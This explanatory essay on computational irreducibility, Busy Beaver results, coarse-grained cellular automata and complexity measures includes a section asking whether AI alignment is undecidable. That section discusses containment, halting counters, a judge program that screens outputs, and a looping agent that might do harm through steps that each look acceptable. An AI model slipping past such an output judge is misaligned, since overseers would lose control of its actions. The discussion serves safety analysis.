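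### Computational irreducibility

Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) introduces a related idea about finite times. A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. Wolfram later wrote in *A New Kind of Science* that the only way to predict such a system is to go through "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself.

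An irreducible process takes a lot of work to predict even with complete information, whereas chaos theory deals with missing information. The logistic map, for example, is chaotic, but if $\varphi$ is a fraction with denominator $q$, one can find the state after a billion steps with about thirty squarings, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $q$ each time.

Wolfram argues that a shortcut requires a predictor that computes in a more sophisticated way than the system does. But many simple systems are universal computers, which can carry out any computation given the right starting state, and he expects that no physical device can do more than that. On this reasoning, no physical predictor could provide a shortcut for such a system. This is persuasive for some runs of a universal computer, and the halting argument with a time limit shows that hard runs exist. It doesn't show that typical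 runs are hard, because a universal computer can also run trivial programs, such as one that only prints zeros. Wolfram's paper proposes, but doesn't prove, that irreducibility is common in nature.

Some cellular automata have a shortcut that gives a later row without simulating the rows before it. The 256 simplest rules are numbered 0 to 255. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern can spread by one cell in each direction per step, so simulating $n$ steps takes about $n^2$ cell updates. But the pattern under Rule 158 is so regular that Zwirn and Delahaye could describe every row directly. With their description, one can write down the roughly two million cells of the millionth row instead of making a trillion updates. They saw no such shortcut for Rule 30 or Rule 110, but left open whether any of the 256 rules lacks one.

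Irreducibility is hard to define. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives the simple version, that the only way to know step $n$ is to go through all the steps before it. But a program could simulate an automaton with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never pass through the automaton's own states, even though it hasn't found a shortcut. Requiring each state to be complicated doesn't work either, since some processes produce only a yes or a no at each step, and neither answer is complicated by itself.

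Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition handles these cases. Let $T(n)$ be the time that the best step-by-step simulation takes to reach step $n$. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its $n$th state, for all $n$, must produce along the way a series of intermediate results that closely track the earlier states. "Closely" means that the time needed to convert each result into the true state becomes negligible, as $n$ grows, compared with $T(n)/n$, the average time per step. They proved that no program can compute the states of such a process faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor.

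A follow-up, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013), separates the condition that no program is faster than the simulation from the stronger condition that every program must go through something like the earlier states. The powers of 3 fail the stronger condition, because one can get $3^{100}$ by squaring $3^{50}$ without computing $3^{99}$. Zwirn's candidate for an irreducible function adds the $k$th binary digit of $3^k$ for every $k$ up to $n$ and keeps one bit of the sum. He writes that it "could well be" irreducible, but doesn't prove it. He also has to assume that a fastest program exists, which isn't true of every problem, although the known exceptions are artificial.

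### Does irreducible mean unpredictable?

Some philosophers have used irreducibility to explain emergence, the appearance of large-scale features that seem new and surprising given what we know about a system's parts. Mark Bedau holds, roughly, that a feature is emergent if simulating the system is the only way to derive it. Irreducibility is supposed to guarantee that future scientists, however clever, will never find another way.

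Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that computational irreducibility, on several readings of the term, does not guarantee unpredictability. If irreducibility means that the halting problem applies, it rules out only a single method that works for all cases, and scientists can use different methods for different cases. If it means that no algorithm scales better as the number of steps grows, it is a claim about the very long run.

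His example for the second reading is a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. One program counts the colony by adding each new bacterium separately, which takes $2^n-1$ additions for $n$ generations. Another doubles the total $n$ times. The doubling program scales far better, but if it does enough unnecessary work on each doubling, the adding program can finish sooner for up to ten generations. How two algorithms scale therefore doesn't determine which is faster over the period somebody cares about.

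A third reading is that prediction is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast exact method for it. But people find good approximate solutions to NP-hard problems all the time, for instance when seating wedding guests. Tabatabaei Ghomi says that scientists never predict with perfect precision or infinitely far ahead. If emergence only requires that perfect prediction be impossible, then everything in nature is emergent, and the concept is useless. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who made some apparently irreducible automata predictable by grouping cells into larger blocks and tracking only the blocks.

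This seems right to us as a reply to Bedau, and it also matters for statistical predictions about AI. It is less reassuring for questions about rare or hidden cases. A forecast that is right 99% of the time is excellent for rain, but it may be useless against someone looking for the remaining 1%, such as a user who tries thousands of prompts to get a poison recipe from a model.

### Is AI alignment undecidable?

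In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues applied Rice's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argued that nobody could ensure such a machine was safe, because it could run arbitrary programs and no procedure can check arbitrary programs for harm.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an operating system works as intended. The response adds that if running arbitrary programs is the problem, designers could build an AI that doesn't run them.

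That last suggestion has held up less well than the others, since developers now routinely let AI agents write and run their own code. But they can put a time limit on that code, which at least ensures that it stops. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues. He developed a formal theory of machine traits, such as being contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

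*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment as undecidable for arbitrary models, and so proposes building only machines that provably halt. A typical neural network already halts each time it produces an output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, one could in principle check its output on all $2^L$ inputs, but in practice this is as infeasible as a blind search for proofs.

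The guarantee also fails when the network runs in a loop, as in an agent that repeatedly takes its own results as input. Melo and colleagues propose restoring it with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of around $2^{80}$ steps (about $10^{24}$) and few enough final states for a group of specialists to examine each one.

They also write that ensuring halting makes alignment and other such properties decidable. That is true if there are finitely many possible inputs, but not otherwise. For any program M, we can build a program W that reads a number $n$, runs M for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. W halts on every input, but it outputs 1 on some input exactly when M eventually halts, so no algorithm can determine for every such W whether it ever outputs 1.

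Gumbau Mezquita bases a related objection on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, who proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement in a standard logical language holds in all finite structures. One can still check any single structure by brute force. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying AI would need a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into, and that no general procedure can provide one.

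A different proposal by Melo and colleagues removes the need to predict what the model will say. Before the system releases an output, a second program, the judge, checks whether it is acceptable for the given input. If it isn't, the system gives a harmless dummy answer instead. As long as the model and the judge always halt, every released output will have the judge's approval. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the designers enforce the property instead of trying to detect it.

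Everything now depends on the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining it is the main practical difficulty, since it would have to capture human values. They also note that halting doesn't guarantee alignment, and that approval of single outputs doesn't automatically extend to an agent that acts in a loop. Such an agent might do harm through a series of steps that each look fine.

### When the program rewrites itself

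None of these theorems requires self-modification. Moore's table never changes, and Cook and Reckhow showed that an ordinary computer can't compute anything new by rewriting its own instructions. So the theorems don't show that a system becomes harder to predict from its specification when it starts to rewrite itself.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it matches its successor in safety, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

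He then concludes that, under the same conditions, no algorithm can tell whether a program that is *known* to be safe will still be safe after its next change. His own example is a counterexample. There, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the rule produces successors that give no output for any input except 0. Every successor is unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present program is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

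However, the conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose 2 is the only forbidden output. The programs W output only 0 or 1, so all of them are provably safe. Let the rule replace W with a successor that reads $n$ and outputs 2 if W gives 1 for any number up to $n$, and 0 otherwise. The successor is safe only if M never stops. So if the rule allows changes like this, even a proof that the present program is safe may not help anyone decide whether the next one will be.

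A designer can choose a more restrictive rule. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem need not apply if the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. Another option is to require a proof of safety before each change, the idea behind the self-rewriting agents discussed in a later section. Gumbau Mezquita also acknowledges that how a particular system will develop is an empirical question.

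Researchers disagree about how often people will meet hard cases if they don't take such precautions. The CSER researchers think it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Wolfram thinks that most physical questions may be answerable only through irreducible amounts of computation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make the strongest claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026). They argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system *will* behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. But those theorems show only that hard cases exist. Finding out how common they are among simple programs requires examining the programs.

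## Small programs studied exhaustively

To find out how common the hard cases are, one can list the shortest possible programs and try to settle every one. The mathematician Tibor Radó turned this into a game, called Busy Beaver, in 1962. Players take all Turing machines with a given number of states and two symbols, 0 and 1, and start each one on a tape of all 0s. Some machines eventually halt and the rest run forever. The aim is to find the longest run among those that halt.

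No algorithm can compute the longest halting run for every number of states. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, because a machine that runs even one step longer than the longest halting run for its size will never halt. But there are only finitely many machines of any given size, and people can work through them using any method they can think of.

### Every machine with five states

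A five-state machine has ten table entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either gives one of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions, five next states) or is empty, and the machine halts if it reaches an empty entry. That makes $21^{10}$ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) cut this to 181,385,789 by filling in entries only when a machine reached them. For example, if the first entry makes the machine write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will do this forever and never use its other nine entries, so one check covers all 794 billion tables that begin this way.

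"Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value" shows whether each five-state, two-symbol Turing machine halts when started on a blank tape, and finds that the longest halting run is 47,176,870 steps. Coq, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, verified the whole argument. A contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in 2024, drawing on two years of work by an online group whose members mostly had no academic post.

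About 97% of the machines either halted or showed a loop within their first 130 steps. Of the 48.4 million machines that halt, only 183 needed a simulation longer than 4,100 steps.

Simulation alone cannot prove that the 133 million non-halting machines run forever. The simplest proof is to show that a machine loops, returning to an earlier configuration either exactly or shifted along the tape. Most of the other proofs use an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The researchers look for a set of configurations that includes the blank tape but no halting configuration, and that the machine can never leave. Finding one proves that the machine never halts, even if its exact path is unknown.

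Loop detection, combined with an invariant method based on which short strings of symbols can occur on the tape, left 6,837 five-state machines unsettled, or about one in 26,500. With four states, the same methods had left only 2 of 858,909. The unsettled share therefore grew about sixteenfold with one more state.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, looks chaotic for about $5.4 \times 10^{51}$ steps and then enters a loop of 8,468,569,863 steps. A computer running a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{27}$ steps. Researchers found the loop only because they had worked out how to skip huge numbers of steps at once.

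Another, Skelet #10, keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, and would halt if they ever got out of step. The counters write numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, each the sum of the previous two) instead of powers of two, so 17 is 13 + 3 + 1. Nobody designed the machine to count this way. The pattern follows from its ten table entries but isn't stated in them, and the proof that the machine never halts depends on noticing it.

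In 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel found that the five-state winner also has a short description. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* explains it as a rule for a single number $x$ that starts at 0. If $x$ is divisible by 3, the rule replaces it with $(5x+18)/3$. If dividing $x$ by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, the rule replaces it with $(5x+22)/3$. If the remainder is 2, the machine halts. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, and first leaves a remainder of 2 at 12,284, after 14 replacements that account for all 47 million of the machine's steps.

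According to Brubaker, the most notable five- and six-state machines so far have all had fairly simple descriptions of this kind, although some researchers had expected the longest-running ones to be "spaghetti code". This is encouraging for anyone hoping to understand programs that nobody wrote. The pattern is partly a selection effect, though, because researchers can say most about the machines they have managed to describe.

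### Six states

Experts have often been too pessimistic about this game. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady solved it in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, continuing what they call a tradition.

They give the figures for up to five states in the table below, and the approximate number of six-state machines. The count of undecided machines comes from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the researchers maintain, and is for 30 October 2026. ("Undecided" means only that nobody has settled the case yet.)

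| States | Machines to check | Longest halting run | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,417 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 858,909 | 107 | 0 |
| 5 | 181,385,789 | 47,176,870 | 0 |
| 6 | about 33 billion | unknown | 1,303 |

Many of the 1,303 undecided six-state machines are so closely related that settling one would settle another. Counting each such group once leaves 608. Either way, people know whether a six-state machine halts in all but about one in 25 million cases. BusyBeaverWiki lists 12,765,773 undecided seven-state machines, but researchers have put much less work into those.

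The longest runs grow far faster than the number of machines. The current six-state record machine, which mxdys discovered in June 2025, halts after more than $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$ steps, where the tower contains $N$ twos and $N$ is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) points out that such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

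This machine runs for too many steps to simulate one by one. Researchers know that it halts because they proved general rules for how its tape changes and used them to skip nearly all of the steps. It is therefore an extreme example of a computationally reducible process. If a six-state machine ran for as long without any such shortcut, no one could find out that it halts, so the list of known champions gives little evidence about how common irreducible machines are.

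AI has become a regular part of this work. The five-state proof was written without AI code completion. For six states, BusyBeaverWiki reports that AI helped solve a substantial portion of the machines, especially among the last thousand. Sometimes it found the solution automatically, and sometimes it turned an existing argument into a computer-checkable proof. The number of undecided groups fell from 1,104 to 1,003 between the end of April and the end of August 2026, and then to 608 in the next two months. The wiki doesn't say how much of this speed-up was due to AI.

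AI's contribution is easier to see on related problems. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proved that 140 programs in Fractran, a language whose programs are lists of fractions, never halt. These were the last undecided programs of their length. In October a contributor shared 22 proofs about machines with two states and five symbols, made with GPT-6 and another AI system, Aristotle. BusyBeaverWiki lists a separate computer check of these proofs from 3 November. Evidently some machines had stayed undecided because nobody had spent enough effort on them, not because they were especially difficult.

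### Antihydra

At least one of the remaining machines seems to be deep. Researchers noticed a six-state machine called Antihydra in June 2024, and a contributor named Racheline soon worked out what it does. Its behaviour can be followed with two numbers, which start at $a=8$ and $b=0$. Each round adds 2 to $b$ if $a$ is even, or subtracts 1 from $b$ if $a$ is odd, and then adds half of $a$, rounded down, to $a$. The machine halts if $b$ ever reaches −1.

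| Round | $a$ | Even or odd | New $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 11 |
| 8 | 135 | odd | 10 |

The Antihydra machine halts only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have come up. Nobody knows whether this ever happens (BusyBeaverWiki, *Antihydra*). The research group bbchallenge notes on its website that if Antihydra did halt, it might be the longest-running six-state machine, so finding the six-state Busy Beaver value requires knowing whether it halts.

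Odd and even numbers seem to come up about equally often, which suggests treating them as coin flips. Let $p$ be the chance that $b$ ever gets to one less than its present value. Half the time this happens at once. The other half of the time $b$ goes up by 2, and it then has to come down by one three times, which has a chance of $p^3$. Therefore

$$p=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}p^3, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (p-1)(p^2+p-1)=0.$$

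The possible solutions between 0 and 1 are $p=1$ and $p=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx 0.618$. The first can't be right, because $b$ rises by half a unit per round on average and so has a chance of never coming back down. To get from $b$ to −1, the value must come down by one $b+1$ times, so the chance of ever halting is about $0.618^{\,b+1}$. This is 62% at the start, when $b$ is 0, and half a per cent after the eight rounds in the table, when $b$ is 10.

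People have followed the sequence much further than eight rounds, partly by using a shortcut. To jump ahead three rounds, you divide $a$ by 8, multiply the quotient by 27, and add what the remainder becomes after three rounds. For example, 27 is 3 × 8 with remainder 3. Three rounds turn 3 into 4, then 6, then 9, so 27 becomes 3 × 27 + 9 = 90, as in the table. The shortcut works for any number of rounds $t$, with $2^t$ and $3^t$ in place of 8 and 27. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote a fast program based on it.

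Researchers have now simulated $2^{38}$ rounds, about 275 billion. Since the machine's steps per round grow with the square of $a$, we estimate that this covers more than $10^{96{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ steps of the original Turing machine. By then $b$ had passed $2^{37}$. If each round is treated as a coin flip, the chance that $b$ ever falls back to −1 from there is less than $10^{-28{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, but whether it does is still an open question.

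The mathematician John Conway's word for such cases was "probviously", a blend of "probably" and "obviously". The calculation isn't a proof, because it assumes that the order of odd and even numbers, which is fixed by the starting value of 8, has no hidden pattern. Mathematicians can't prove that assumption. They also can't prove the weaker claim that odd numbers never make up more than two thirds of the total, which would be enough. BusyBeaverWiki relates the difficulty to an old open question by Kurt Mahler about the powers of 3/2.

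Arguments from chance have gone wrong in this field before. Blanchard and colleagues mention machines that were certain to halt according to a poor probability model, but that researchers then proved would run forever. The five-state winner was also an unlikely case. If a third of numbers leave a remainder of 2, the chance of making 14 replacements without halting is $(2/3)^{14}$, or about one in 290. That isn't surprising for the record-holder among 181 million machines, because a search for the longest run favours machines with unlikely runs. But luck on this scale is not enough to make Antihydra halt, since its chance of halting is far smaller than one in 33 billion. If it halts, it will be because its sequence has some structure that nobody has noticed.

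Even when researchers know a machine's complete rules and starting state, they can't always tell whether it will halt. BusyBeaverWiki lists one six-state machine with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of entering a loop.

With more states, a machine can encode a famous open problem. A 25-state machine searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, so it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

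Other machines search for a contradiction in a system of axioms. One with 748 states does this for ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove that it does. Blanchard and colleagues cite a version with 432 states that has not yet been verified. For the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports a machine with 372 states. These figures are upper limits on how many states are needed, since people built the machines by hand and much smaller ones may exist.

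### Rule 30

The 256 simplest cellular automata have even shorter specifications than five-state Turing machines. Under Rule 30, a cell's new colour depends on two conditions: whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is black. The cell turns black if exactly one of these conditions holds. Starting from one black cell, written as 1, the first rows are:

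```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The left side of the pattern soon becomes regular, but the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on) looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three open questions about this column. Does it ever settle into a repeating pattern? Do black and white cells each make up half of it in the long run? Does finding the $n$th cell always take at least about $n$ steps of computation? In the terms used here, the first question is about property prediction, the second is about statistical prediction, and the third is about the minimum computation needed for exact prediction.

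Two neighbouring columns can't both end up repeating, which is close to a "no" to the first question and has a short proof. In Rule 30, a cell's present and next colours, together with its right neighbour's present colour, determine its left neighbour's present colour. Two neighbouring columns therefore determine every column to their left, and if both repeated from some row on, all of those columns would too. A column far enough to the left would still be white for a full cycle after that row, so it would have to stay white forever. But it can't, because the black left edge of the pattern moves out by one cell in every row and eventually reaches it. The argument fails for a single column, which doesn't determine its neighbours.

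### Predicting a blurred picture

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. For each rule, they divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block with a single cell, according to a fixed dictionary. The attempt succeeds if the new cells follow a rule of their own. For every starting row, running the original rule for $N$ steps and then translating the result must give the same row as translating first and then running the new rule for one step.

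Rule 146 also produces random-looking patterns, and one can check it by hand. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black only if exactly one of its neighbours is black.

Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row at the previous step. A black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so if any of the three was black before, all three were, along with the cells on either side. If none of them was black before, the middle one had two white neighbours and would have stayed white. By the same argument, five in a row can come only from seven, and seven only from nine. Nine black cells in a row always shrink to seven, then five, then three.

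Suppose a row of cells under Rule 146 is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as black if all its cells are black and white otherwise. After three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. This makes it possible to predict what will happen to large black areas under Rule 146 without following the complicated patterns around them.

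Israeli and Goldenfeld used searches of this kind to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They suspected that they failed only because they lacked computing power, since the number of dictionaries grows so quickly with block size. For a two-colour result, there are 65,534 useful dictionaries with blocks of four cells and more than 4 billion with blocks of five. Other researchers have since developed faster search methods, such as the one in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), so 240 may not be the final count.

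The successes include Rule 110, which is a universal computer and therefore has undecidable long-run behaviour. But the prediction for Rule 110, though correct, is almost uninformative. Under this rule, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. If the dictionary maps that sequence to black and every other block of five to white, the blurred picture is entirely white after one step and stays that way.

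Even the result for Rule 146 is weaker than it sounds, because the simple rule almost always predicts white when each cell starts out black or white at random. A block is then still black after 30 steps only if 63 particular cells were all black at the start, which has a chance of about one in $9 \times 10^{18}$. The simple rule therefore leaves out the behaviour that makes Rule 146 interesting.

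Other reductions keep more of the behaviour. Rule 184 models traffic on a one-lane road, with black cells as cars that move to the right when there is a gap. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a three-colour rule that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams. They also reduced a 14-colour universal automaton to a four-colour one whose cells never change colour. The reduced version reproduces three kinds of lasting structure in the original, but not the more complicated activity around them.

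From further experiments they argue, without a general proof, that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because scientists rarely want every detail. We think the 240 successes show that a rule can be irreducible cell by cell and still have some predictable feature, but they don't show that anybody will care about that feature. The search tried every dictionary it could and kept whatever worked, whereas somebody who wants to predict a real system usually starts with a question.

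### Random programs and selected ones

In the Busy Beaver results, hard cases make up a tiny share of machines with up to six states. This is weak evidence about much larger machines, and the share can depend on details of the machine. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that if the tape has an end on one side, a single algorithm can solve the halting problem for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows. This is possible because most random machines soon run off the end of the tape.

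These counts also give every possible table equal weight, whereas evolution and training select organisms and neural networks for what they do. Selection can make a large difference. In the Busy Beaver game, a typical five-state machine halts or starts looping within 130 steps, but selecting for long halting runs leads to a machine that takes 47 million. Selection can also favour predictability. Programmers throw away code they can't follow, and an animal whose heart beat unpredictably would leave few offspring. So we can't infer from a census of random programs whether selected systems are harder or easier to predict than random ones of the same size.

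A five-state machine also takes only about 44 bits to specify, while the files of Kimi K3 contain more than 12 trillion bits. Some of the methods still carry over in principle. For example, an invariant works for a program of any length if someone can find one and check that every step preserves it.

The five-state result covers only the blank starting tape. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, no algorithm can determine for every starting tape whether that machine will halt, even though its behaviour on the blank tape is settled. Predicting a language model's behaviour is closer to predicting a machine's behaviour on every starting tape, since each new prompt is like a different starting tape.

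## Mathematical models of systems that keep gaining structure

Most machines in the Busy Beaver census build very little before they halt or start looping, so the results can't show whether a system gets harder to predict as it builds more. Answering that requires a measure of structure. The amount of information in the system's state, the most obvious measure, barely grows in a deterministic system.

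### Information grows with the logarithm of time

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program is likely to be much shorter than one that lists the flips. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount.

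Suppose a system has rules $S$, starting state $M_0$ and no outside inputs. A program that contains the rules, the starting state and the number $t$ can run the system for $t$ steps and print the result $M_t$. Therefore

$$K(M_t) \le K(S) + K(M_0) + K(t) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ covers the instructions for doing the run. Writing $t$ in binary takes about $\log_2 t$ bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. After a trillion steps, the state contains only about 40 bits more than the specification, and doubling the running time adds one more. The millionth row of Rule 30 has about two million random-looking cells, but the rule number and the row number take only 28 bits between them.

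Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that $K(M_t)$ also can't fall far below $K(t)$ if the system never repeats a state, because anyone who has $M_t$ can find $t$ by running the system until that state appears. A typical 1,000-bit number takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but $2^{1000}$ takes only a few dozen. The system therefore contains far less information after exactly $2^{1000}$ steps than it did at a typical step shortly before.

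The same bound applies to a trained network. Its weights contain no more information than the training code, the data, the seed that fixes the random choices, and the number of steps combined. The bound is loose for a language model, because the training text probably takes up more space than the weights. It is tighter for AlphaZero, whose megabytes of weights follow from the rules of the game, a fairly short program and a seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that on the standard theories of information AlphaZero seems to have learned little or nothing, which is clearly wrong.

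Outside inputs and truly random events, such as mutations that depend on quantum effects, can add information to a system. But a million random mutations add information even if they only produce junk, so structure has to mean something other than information.

### Logical depth and sophistication

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed measuring an object's *logical depth*, the time needed to produce it from a description at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program already contains the flips and just prints them.

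The list of which five-state machines halt in the Busy Beaver game is an example of a deep object. Written out, it needs one bit per machine, or about 181 million bits. But someone who knows only how many of the machines halt, a number with 26 binary digits, can recover the whole list by running them all side by side until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. This takes 47,176,870 rounds. The same method works for longer programs, but the wait grows faster than any computable function. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) uses a list of this kind as its example of a string with a short description and very complicated structure.

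AlphaZero's weights are probably deep as well. The code that produced them is short, but running it took thousands of hours on specialised chips, and nobody knows of an equally short program that would produce the same weights much faster.

Depth also can't appear suddenly. Bennett proved a "slow growth law", which *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) summarises as the principle that no easy process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. *Organized Complexity* (2016) applies the law to evolving systems. Copying a deep sequence is easy, but it requires an original that is already deep.

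Logical depth measures the computation needed to get from a specification to what the system later becomes. It doesn't measure the difficulty of predicting a finished model such as Kimi, since anyone who downloads the weights skips the computation that produced them.

The second measure, *sophistication*, splits the description of an object into a program, which holds the regularities, and data, which hold everything else. The program must halt on every input, and the two parts together may be at most $c$ bits longer than the object's shortest description. The sophistication is the length of the shortest program that meets these conditions. For coin flips, the program only has to print its data, so the sophistication is low. For a long book, the program might contain the spelling and grammar of English, and the data would pick out the particular sentences.

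Antunes and colleagues proved that the two measures nearly agree if each running time is replaced by the length of the shortest program that halts after running at least that long. They also found that, for some strings, a small increase in the allowance $c$ lowers sophistication by three quarters of the string's length, so that what counted as structure now counts as noise. Finzi and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, no given formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit, which is often only a few thousand bits. So nobody can hope to prove that Kimi's files are highly sophisticated, even though they contain trillions of bits.

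### A theorem about open-ended evolution

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used these measures to study the conditions under which structure keeps growing. They model an organism or a population as a deterministic system, and its environment as a string of symbols that may change over time. The system is *adapted* at a given moment if a program of at most $\epsilon$ bits can compute the environment from the system's state. In their example, an organism that has to find food on a grid is adapted if a short set of rules, representing biochemistry, turns its genome into the food's coordinates.

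Under one definition, evolution is *open-ended* if, at every time, some later state will be more complex than the present one. If complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, a program that merely counts 1, 2, 3 meets this definition. A *strong* version therefore requires complexity to keep growing without large drops. Its measures of complexity are sophistication, a variant of sophistication, and a form of logical depth converted into program length, all of which give random objects low values.

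Their main theorem is that if a system's adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute when those states will occur. The proof for sophistication goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose some program A computes, for every $i$, the time of the $i$th adapted state.
2. Then a single fixed program, made up of the system's specification and A, turns the number $i$ into the $i$th adapted state.
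3. Most numbers have no description much shorter than their own binary digits. If $i$ is one of these, the fixed program together with $i$ is close to the shortest description of the state. This is because anyone who has the state can recover $i$ by generating the adapted states in order until it turns up.
4. In this description, the fixed program holds the regularities and $i$ is the data. The state's sophistication is therefore at most about the length of the fixed program, plus a term of order $\log\log i$. (Even for $i=10^{80}$, $\log_2\log_2 i$ is only about 8.)
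5. Such values of $i$ never stop coming up, so sophistication keeps falling back to the same low level. This contradicts strong open-ended evolution, so there is no such program A.

By the same reasoning, no algorithm can find infinitely many of the adapted states. If the adaptation times are computable, structure can't keep growing steadily.

This argument gives less support than it seems to for the idea that the gap widens as systems gain structure, because it also works if $i$ simply counts the system's steps. The fixed program is then just the specification with instructions for running it, so at most times a system's state is hardly more sophisticated than its specification. If physics were deterministic and computable, this would be true of the living world at nearly every moment in its history, and sophistication would not measure whatever evolution has been accumulating.

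We think the theorem also limits which systems can be open-ended in the strong sense. A program can confirm that a state is adapted by trying every program of up to $\epsilon$ bits on it until one outputs the environment. So a computer that can run both the system and its environment can keep finding adapted states as long as there are more to find. But the theorem rules out any such search when evolution is open-ended in the strong sense. So it seems that no system with a computable environment that anyone could actually run has this kind of growth across all its adapted states.

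Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give an example that fits this conclusion, Chaitin's mathematical model of Darwinian evolution. The organisms in the model are programs that output numbers, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a randomly chosen program that takes the current organism as input and outputs a new one, which replaces the current organism if it is fitter. Chaitin proved that this random search does far better than trying every possibility and comes fairly close to intelligent design of the programs.

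Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe a version without randomness. At each step, the system searches every program within a certain number of mutations of the current one and picks the one that runs longest before halting. If this brings no improvement, it searches a wider area at the next step. The chosen programs produce the Busy Beaver numbers one after another, and the depth of these numbers grows steadily, so the system meets the strong definition. But picking the longest-running program requires solving the halting problem, so no computer can run the system. The limit does not apply to it only for that reason, and for the same reason it has no specification in the sense used here.

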